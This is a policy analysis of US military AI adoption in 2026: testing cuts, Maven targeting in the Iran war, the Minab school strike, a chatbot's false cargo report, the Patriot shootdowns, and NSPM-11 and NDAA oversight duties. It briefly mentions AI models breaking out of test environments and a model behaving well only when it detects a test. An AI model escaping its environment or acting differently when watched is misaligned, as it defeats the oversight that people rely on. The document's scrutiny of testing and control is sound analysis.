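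The model also leaves out the ways precautions can improve performance and counts only the delay they cause. A detector that misses half the vehicles among trees is both unsafe and ineffective, and tests that expose the fault improve both its safety and its performance. A failed targeting aid mainly harms the troops who rely on it and the civilians near its targets, rather than every competitor, as the model assumes. This gives a government more reason to be careful with its own soldiers than the model implies, and perhaps less reason to be careful with foreign civilians.

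Enmity is the part of the model that applies best in practice. Officials who believe that losing would be as bad as a disaster will accept very large risks to avoid losing, even if that belief is wrong and the race has no single winner.

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that spending on military AI was too small to qualify as an arms race. Political scientists usually use that term when rivals raise their military spending unusually fast in response to each other. Scharre worried more that talk of a race would lead militaries to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. This can happen without higher spending, because skipping tests saves money.

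The part of his argument about spending may be out of date. Steckler puts American defence appropriations at about $1 trillion for 2026, the highest on record. The Pentagon's latest budget request, for $1.5 trillion, includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". That is only about 0.3 per cent of the request, but it excludes AI bought through other programmes. The distinction between spending and testing still matters for policy, because a limit on AI budgets would not restore a cancelled test, and a government can test well while increasing its budget.

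### The case for going faster

American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently asked for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Early in the full-scale war with Russia, some Ukrainian leaders resisted small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, because they seemed crude. Russia gained an advantage before those leaders changed their minds. China is also adopting military AI, so the United States cannot assume that its rivals will wait.

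Better tools can also make a large difference quickly. Steckler cites a 2025 CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit that needs 30 drones to get through has to launch 40 instead of 200. The strikes are still not very precise.

The best argument for fielding systems early is that some faults appear only in use. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system; it now takes as little as two weeks. Several American companies whose products had performed poorly in Ukraine improved them through battlefield testing. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when something goes wrong with a system, his side stops using it.

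That method suits cheap drones with human pilots, who can see a drone miss its target or lose its signal. It suits targeting software less well, because an officer who approves a civilian's name on a target list may never learn of the mistake, and so has no reason to stop using the list.

Supporters of speed can also point to slow adoption. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025, it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, compared with less than $1,000 for most expendable drones in Ukraine.

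Testing was not the main cause of Replicator's problems. Two officials involved in the programme blamed bureaucracy, and Steckler describes old contracting methods, a selection committee that may have lacked expertise, and responsibility split between two offices. The drones had too little of the right testing and were unprepared for the electronic jamming in Ukraine. Steckler also cites a RAND estimate that tests take up 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, so removing tests altogether would leave most of the cost in place.

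Rushing can lengthen a programme. Lockheed began work on THAAD, a missile defence system, in 1992 and started tests in 1995. After years of failures, the company told Congress that hurried development and poor quality control had caused them. The first system entered service in 2008.

### How far adoption has gone

Military use of AI has spread unevenly. Office staff quickly took up general-purpose models, as the 2 million weekly users of GenAI.mil show, and targeting staff were as quick to take up Maven. Steckler repeats the account of an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

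These figures measure how fast staff can process targets, not how well they choose them. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day, which is well below the claimed capacity. If each target needed three 20-minute checks, 5,000 targets a day would require 208 reviewers on duty at all times. Steckler adds that the faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting.

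Physical systems have spread more slowly. Uncrewed systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Technical limits, which a waiver cannot remove, explain much of this. The best object-recognition models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

### Equipment that crews leave behind

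Soldiers can refuse to use a tool they do not trust. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames the lack of doctrine and training. He also describes the Shadow, a drone that the US Army paired with Apache helicopters for about a decade. Some units deployed without their Shadows because they had more reliable aircraft. The Shadow was not an AI system, but its history shows that units may not use equipment even when they are ordered to adopt it.

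Kane and Chaudhry apply this argument to the 30-day rule. They argue that if nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and bypass it, so a rule meant to speed up adoption will slow it down.

Testing a tool before fielding it can lead to more use, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 30 per cent of crews would use a tool over the next year if the Pentagon fielded it today, but 80 per cent would use it for the remaining nine months if the Pentagon tested it for three months first. Crews would average 3.6 months of use without the testing and 7.2 months with it. Immediate fielding would produce more use only if more than 60 per cent of crews would use the untested tool.

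Wider use of a tool helps only if the tool works. Users are likely to distrust a tool when its failures are obvious and endanger them, as on a warship under attack. Office workers and targeting staff may instead accept a fluent answer without checking it, so an untested model can spread quickly among them. Commanders cannot learn about its mistakes from its popularity. The argument from trust is therefore a good reason to test equipment that crews' lives depend on, but software that harms other people needs testing even if everyone is happy to use it.

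### What practitioners think

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people who work on security or AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people through professional networks and collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years.

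When asked to weigh speed against safety, 38 per cent of respondents chose a balance, 32 per cent favoured safety and 29 per cent favoured speed. The survey's summary describes this as a slight tilt towards caution, but the gap between the safety and speed groups is about three people. The question was about AI development in general, so the answers do not show what respondents think about fielding a military system after 30 days.

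Other survey answers bear more directly on the Pentagon's choices. Sixty-two per cent of respondents ranked decisions that move too fast for human command among the top three risks of military AI. Respondents rated testing and evaluating models highest among six ways to reduce catastrophic risk. In written comments, several said that the government cannot check AI systems independently.

The same people were impatient with bureaucracy. In about a quarter of the comments on what holds back military AI, respondents blamed slow procurement. Others blamed a shortage of staff who understand AI, or data that different systems cannot share. One respondent complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control". Many practitioners apparently want both faster procurement and better testing. They could have both, because most of the delays they describe happen outside testing.

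The survey supports only limited conclusions because its sample was entirely American and not random. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that it may over-represent people who already worry about AI. Chaudhry's employer, the Future of Life Institute, supported the survey, and the acknowledgements thank him, so the survey and his article with Kane are not evidence independent of each other. Respondents also answered before the public learned, later in July, that several AI models had broken out of their test environments, and some might now answer differently.

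### From October to December 2026

The pressure for speed continued into the autumn. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon also began a trial of AI for managing classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

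On 27 October the head of research and engineering ordered a study of how to bring more commercial AI onto classified networks. The study will consider a common security approval, so that a supplier would not need a separate one from each part of the department, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. This could save time without removing any test of whether a model works. However, the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

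Hegseth's memorandum named seven projects that were to set the pace. Each had six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The claim that it had said nothing is too strong, because the department had made announcements about some of the projects.

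GenAI.mil is clearly in use, but it opened a month before the memorandum. For Swarm Forge, which tests new ways of fighting with AI, the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for an event in Florida on 22 to 26 June. Jamison (2026) announced the selection in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* before the event, so the article does not cover what happened there.

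MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* dates the launch of Agent Network, the targeting aid, to 25 June, two weeks before the deadline. But the launch was only an announcement. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, wrote the next day that the system "will undergo" testing and operational evaluation. There is little public evidence that the projects on simulation, deterrence and turning intelligence into weapons have been demonstrated. By early December the department had not publicly confirmed or denied missing the deadline, and no test results for Agent Network had surfaced.

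## What has gone wrong when AI was used before it was ready

Hegseth's policy accepts that users will find some faults after a system enters service. Several military systems have already failed in use. Official investigators explained the oldest case in detail, but public accounts of the newest ones rely mostly on anonymous officials.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq were mature systems that the US Army had tested for decades. Their software misclassified one of the aircraft, a British Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed a missile heading for them. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, from the Australian Army's professional development site, The Cove, reports that the crew sent and then repeated the electronic query that asks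 an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, then fired one missile in self-defence. The missile destroyed the Tornado three minutes after the software misclassified it.

The crew followed the correct procedure, which included sending a query to check whether the target was friendly. But neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed would answer, so the crew could not tell from the lack of a reply which one they were facing.

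Patriot software also misidentified the US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon's leaders, examined these incidents. It called the Patriot a "substantial success" for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But it also found, as quoted in MIT Technology Review, that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, when crews have no time to think, but in Iraq friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

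With so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. The United States deployed 40 batteries and its allies another 22. If each battery had detected 500 friendly aircraft a day for three weeks, and the software had mistaken one in 100,000 for a missile, the crews would have seen six or seven false missiles, almost as many as the real ones they shot down.

The Patriot's operators also had little other information. According to SpaceNews, the task force found that identification systems had performed poorly and that the military could not combine the Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The task force wanted operators to play a greater part in choosing targets, but they can use that authority well only if they can see signs that the software is wrong.

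The Army's own researchers had reached a similar view in 2004. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, explains that they blamed "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators. The researchers also blamed crews for misusing the automation. Hawley, an Army psychologist, led efforts to keep Patriot crews vigilant after the shootdowns and draws on that experience in *Patriot Wars*.

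The Pentagon should have expected the problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the task force as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that its members were puzzled by the lack of a robust fix. Another test might only have confirmed what officials already knew.

Blaming the crew first can hide faults like these. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, compares the Patriot case with the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the ship's crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

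The evidence on the Patriot is strong because an advisory panel and the Army's researchers investigated separately and agreed on the main points. But the panel's full report is classified, so outsiders can check only its summary.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN how a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the steps in CNN's account:

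1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
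5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

The second use of AI made the mistake from the first harder to notice. An officer may be wary of a chatbot's answer, but will usually assume that a trained analyst has checked the sources behind a formatted report. The earlier fishing boat example went wrong in the same way, because the agent stored a guess in the same form as an observation.

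The analyst's check failed, and so did any review before the report went out. The check before boarding worked, but CNN does not explain what prompted it. The military has a dependable last barrier if officials always trace such claims to their source before acting, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no common guidelines for catching them.

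CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. The difference may matter little, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the military does not comment on specific intelligence reports but verifies its intelligence rigorously. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and so add little independent evidence.

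One source said the report "almost started a war". An armed boarding would have been a serious provocation, but nobody can know how China would have responded.

The chatbot's mistake was a common one. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and answering questions about documents the model can read is a different task. Even so, a chatbot that is right 99 per cent of the time will produce about ten false reports in every thousand. The Pentagon could require each factual claim in a report to link to its source, and a second person to open that source before anyone acts. In this case, that would have meant comparing one claim with the intelligence about one manifest.

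### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System was central to the American attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They say this was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) attributes the information about Claude's role to media reports.

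Accounts differ on what the figure of 1,000 counts. In some it is the number of targets the software suggested, and in others it is roughly the number that American forces hit. If both are right, either the military hit almost as many targets as the software suggested, or the reports use one figure for two different things. A public count of rejected suggestions would help to show how much people changed the software's list, but it would miss any sites that planners may have removed before the software ranked the rest.

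Much less is known about Maven's accuracy. The only public figures are from 2024, before the war. Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody, even inside the programme, can say how many of its identifications were correct. That claim is too strong, because outsiders cannot rule out a classified record, but the Pentagon has published nothing to contradict it.

The number of strikes does not show how often the targets were wrong. A photograph of a destroyed building shows that the missile hit the right coordinates, but not that the building was what planners thought it was. Investigators could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days. If they checked 300 and found three that were not what the records said, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent, or between about 27 and 375 of the 13,000 targets. Even this wide range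 would be far more informative than the total number of strikes. To learn how many of the mistakes came from Maven, investigators would also need to know what the software had suggested and what people had changed.

Intelligence officials want to go faster still, using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. If each decision received the three 20-minute checks assumed earlier, that pace would require 1,000 reviewers on duty at all times.

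### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials directly involved in it. They describe a series of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

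The first failures happened years before the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders.

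The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry in a database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual work. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing problems with the system in 2020.

In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Staff entered the site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven helped staff finish in minutes much of the target-list work that had previously taken hours.

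Further checks could still have stopped the strike. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Hegseth dismantled most of them, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the school site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials chose not to involve the teams in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

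American targeting doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Centcom carried it out. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The command had a practical way to do so, which was to compare each of 1,000 targets with a recent satellite image. At 15 minutes per target, this would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 31 analysts, and they could have done much of it before the war began. They would still have needed recent images and enough training to recognise a school.

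In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the evidence so far pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not a discrete AI error. The September account adds that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though investigators could not explain why.

The two accounts are compatible. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude misidentified the building in an image. The entry was wrong before anyone put it into Maven, and some of the people who might have questioned it thought the software would. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that checks intelligence for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it has already caught some. This suggests that engineers could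 have built such a check before the war.

The evidence is moderately strong. Satellite images independently confirm that the school was separate from the compound, and several officials described the investigation. However, officials may want to shift blame from their own offices to a database or a supplier. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits the same findings to Bloomberg, so it is not separate confirmation.

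A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in a non-binding report in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

The Pentagon's report could settle many of the remaining questions. Officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay the report's release. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could postpone that deadline by keeping the investigation open. The Pentagon had still not given a cause for the strike by 22 November,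 according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian regional outlet's summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

### Failures during trials

A failure during a trial is very different because the developers can still fix the fault before anyone depends on the system. In August 2025 Reuters reported on the US Navy's tests of uncrewed boats off California. One boat stalled, and another hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. In a separate test, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the sea. Reuters attributed the failures to software faults and human error.

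These accidents were embarrassing, and one put a person in danger, but they also gave the Navy information it needed. A boat that accelerates without warning is much easier to investigate off California than in battle, where the crew may not know whether the cause is a fault, jamming or an enemy attack.

As with the vehicle detector, a series of trials without failures proves little if the trials were few or easy. A trial is harder when people try to fool the system. Steckler mentions US Marines who fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, which showed the developers its weaknesses without an enemy having to expose them.

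A trial improves safety only if someone records the failure, finds its cause and delays fielding until tests show that the repair works. The repair may cause new faults. Steckler gives the example of self-driving cars whose developers trained them on crash data. The cars learned to swerve so sharply that they crashed more often. After fixing the boat that accelerated under tow, the Navy would therefore need to repeat the tests that the boat had already passed.

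Trials can also show that a programme is in trouble. If the same fault keeps returning, or a basic one appears just before fielding, earlier tests were probably inadequate.

### Which failures earlier tests could have caught

Separating the model or software from the people who used it and the institution around them shows which kind of test was missing:

| Case | Model or software | Use | Institution | Useful earlier test |
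|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Took friendly aircraft for missiles | Crews trusted the automation | Left a known problem without a robust fix | Trials with many friendly aircraft and few missiles |
| Chinese ship | Misidentified the cargo | The analyst circulated a false answer | Had no common standard for checking AI's output | Questions about past cargoes whose contents are known |
| Minab | No public evidence of a misidentification | Some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Left databases unconnected, rushed targeting and cut civilian-harm teams | An exercise with outdated entries in the target list |
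| Drone boats | Software faults | Human error | Found the faults before combat | The trials themselves |

The analyst's command might have learned that the chatbot was unreliable by benchmarking the model alone. But such a benchmark would have done little to prevent the error at Minab, because a classifier could score perfectly on images of military vehicles while the target database still listed a school as a naval facility.

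A test of the whole targeting process would have been more useful there. In an exercise, testers could secretly add 20 outdated entries to a list of 1,000 possible targets and count how many reach the final list. If 15 did, the commander would learn that the checks were failing, even if every piece of software was working as designed. The exercise would also show whether staff were expecting Maven to do a check it did not do. Testers could also plant a false intelligence report to see whether anyone traces its claims to their source before sending out a boarding team.

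Such tests help only if officials act on the results. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's problem was already known, and the Government Accountability Office had warned about the target database six years before the war. An exercise might have shown Centcom that outdated targets were getting through. Its leaders would still have had to allow more time for planning, and the Pentagon would have had to keep the nine people it cut from Centcom's civilian-harm team.

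## Offices, laws and policies that give defence bodies a safety duty

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could warn the Pentagon about problems with its target database but could not make it fix them. Tests and audits prevent harm only if someone has both the duty and the power to act on them. Several American offices and laws divide that duty for AI, but none of the offices can both test a system independently and order a unit to stop using it.

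### The operational test office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees trace this decision to scandals over weapons testing, citing the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

The president nominates the director of the Operational Test and Evaluation Office and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The armed services run most operational tests, but the director must approve the test plan for a major weapon. The weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on the results. The secretary may still approve production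 after an unfavourable report, so the director's main power is to make faults hard to ignore.

That power suits a missile, which the Pentagon tests in small numbers before it orders thousands. A language model has no production run to delay, and the Pentagon may buy it as a service without creating a major weapon programme. The Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI also currently excludes generative AI. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

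### The cut of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices and end contractors' support. He also put all the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

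Sources disagree about how large the office was before the cut. The Government Accountability Office audited the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), but even its own figures differ:

| Who is counted | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, from GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 66 per cent |
| Authorised civilian posts, from GAO's slides as quoted in the letter | 126 | 30 | 76 per cent |
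| Civilians, from a defence official quoted by DefenseScoop | 82 | 30 | 63 per cent |
| Civilians and military staff, from the same official | 94 | 45 | 52 per cent |

The last row is probably why some accounts say Hegseth cut the office roughly in half. Among civilians, who make up most of the staff, the cut was closer to two-thirds. GAO's table lists 45 posts for January 2026. If all are civilian, as the heading indicates, the office has regained some of the posts it lost. But 45 is also the total Hegseth allowed for civilian and military staff together, so the January figure may include both.

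The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the loss of staff may not explain the whole reduction. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about three to almost six, or to about four if the office does now have 45 civilian posts.

The letter quotes GAO's interviews with the staff who oversee programmes. Some had to take on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months they also lacked access to the contractor-managed central store of test data. GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", though this does not show that any already have.

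Hegseth said he made the decision because an internal review had found work that was redundant or not required by law and that slowed the delivery of good systems. He expected it to save more than $300 million a year. The members of Congress wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had given them no analysis to support the decision.

Congress created the office to have weapons reviewed again by people outside the service that wants them, so some duplication is deliberate, as it is in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme. Hegseth's argument would be reasonable if the office had merely repeated the services' tests without adding this independent review. According to the letter, the services are also reducing their own testing, which makes the second review more valuable.

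Hegseth's dismissals included the office's senior executives. GAO had found that their rank put the office on a more equal footing with the generals and admirals who lead weapon programmes. A junior official may find it harder to get a general to act on a critical report.

The cut matters for AI even though the office mainly oversees conventional weapons. Some new systems reach troops through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early fielding. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts. GAO reported concerns that the services may use this route to avoid operational tests, and asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

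Congress responded to the cut with section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. According to the letter, the secretary has not complied. An independent director can do little if the secretary can dismiss two-thirds of the staff in a week, and GAO has raised the related question of whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing.

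By 31 July 2026 the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, although the law requires it to give Congress an unclassified version of any classified report. The annual reports were one of the few public sources on faults in major weapons.

### The Pentagon's AI office

The Chief Digital and AI Office spreads AI through the department and writes guidance on using it responsibly. Its small responsible-AI staff has in practice taken on assurance, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In spring 2026 the staff began developing clearer testing procedures. Already short-staffed in February, it then lost people to a programme that paid employees to resign and to an order to return to the office.

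The responsible-AI staff also lacks the test office's independence. A staff member who finds a serious fault on day 25 of Hegseth's 30-day schedule for new models has to raise it with the leaders responsible for meeting that schedule. Those leaders may well listen, but no law protects the finding or requires it to be reported to Congress.

### What Memorandum 11 requires

The broadest American duty to make military AI safe comes from *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It requires national security agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

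The memorandum defines each word. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied conditions, including ones its designers did not intend it for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action.

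These definitions are good but set no thresholds. Suppose the vehicle detector finds 92 per cent of military vehicles on dry ground and 60 per cent in snow. It has maintained "a level of performance", so one agency could call it robust while another rejected it. Steerability is even harder to check, because a general-purpose model may appear to pursue the right objective only when it detects a test.

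Trump's orders were meant to supply some of the missing detail. The ones most relevant to safety are:

| Due | What officials must produce | Who must produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The secretary of war |
| 3 September 2026 | A policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
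| 3 September 2026 | A plan for computing power that should include an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director |
| 3 October 2026 | A strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | The secretary of war, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The secretary of war, through the head of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
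| No date | Research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | All the agencies |

The test methods could be the most useful item, because they might make the four words measurable. However, the NSA specialises in intercepting communications and protecting networks, so its methods may be better at showing whether an enemy can break into a detector than whether the detector can tell a tank from a lorry. Officials have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them.

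Responsibility is less clear than the table suggests. Specific officials must write certain documents, but the duty to assure AI falls on the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Trump also makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but that sentence refers to the obligations in a passage about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not clearly make anyone accountable for technical failures, such as a detector that fails in snow.

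The memorandum provides no funding, and no one can enforce it in court. It also bars suppliers from disabling a system without the government's approval, so the agencies that use a faulty model decide whether to stop it.

### Supporters and critics

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, gives the most favourable detailed reading of Trump's national security AI memorandum. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, he argues that Trump requires both speed and safeguards. The government depends on models that it did not build and could not easily replace, so it needs its own ways to check them. Nguyen thinks the memorandum starts to create these, including standard tests and a test range. He also thinks Congress should write the main safeguards into law and fund independent evaluation.

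In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco also welcomes the updated policies and the plans to hire more technical staff. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity with the Biden administration than Trump's language suggests. He supports the emphasis on human accountability but doubts that the administration will respect the checks that make accountability work.

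Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead sees a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, makes a more specific criticism in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed closer scrutiny, and listed the minimum steps agencies had to take to manage risk. Trump rescinded it and its associated guidance without including a similar framework in the new memorandum.

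EPIC's description is accurate, but EPIC wrote it four days after Trump signed the memorandum. The governance policy due in September could restore some of these minimum steps, since Trump wants it to resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Until such a policy applies, agencies have a general duty to make AI robust but no list of steps they must take first.

Nguyen calls the memorandum's standard precise, which is too generous because the standard has no thresholds. His broader argument is sound, because an agency cannot verify a supplier's claims without tests of its own. But those tests depend on the test range, the methods and the staff, and Trump made the range subject to the availability of funds. Kane and Chaudhry think several of the orders are the right priorities but will remain aspirations until Congress funds them.

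### What Congress ordered

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gives the Pentagon more specific duties than the memorandum does. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the department to set up a team to assess AI models. The head of the AI office leads the team, and its members come from offices across the department.

The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models that the department uses or may buy. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and time periods for validating models. More dangerous uses should receive more thorough assessment. The secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system.

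*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) creates a more senior body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee considers systems more advanced than any that exist today, including artificial general intelligence, which Congress does not define. Its tasks include assessing whether people could override such systems by technical or other means. It must meet at least every three months.

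The two sections set these dates:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Establish the steering committee |
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the assessment team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name organisations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| 31 January 2027 | Send Congress the steering committee's report and publish the unclassified part |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

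The steering committee's mandate ends in December 2027 and the team's in December 2030. The secretary must brief Congress within 30 days after each of the team's main steps is complete.

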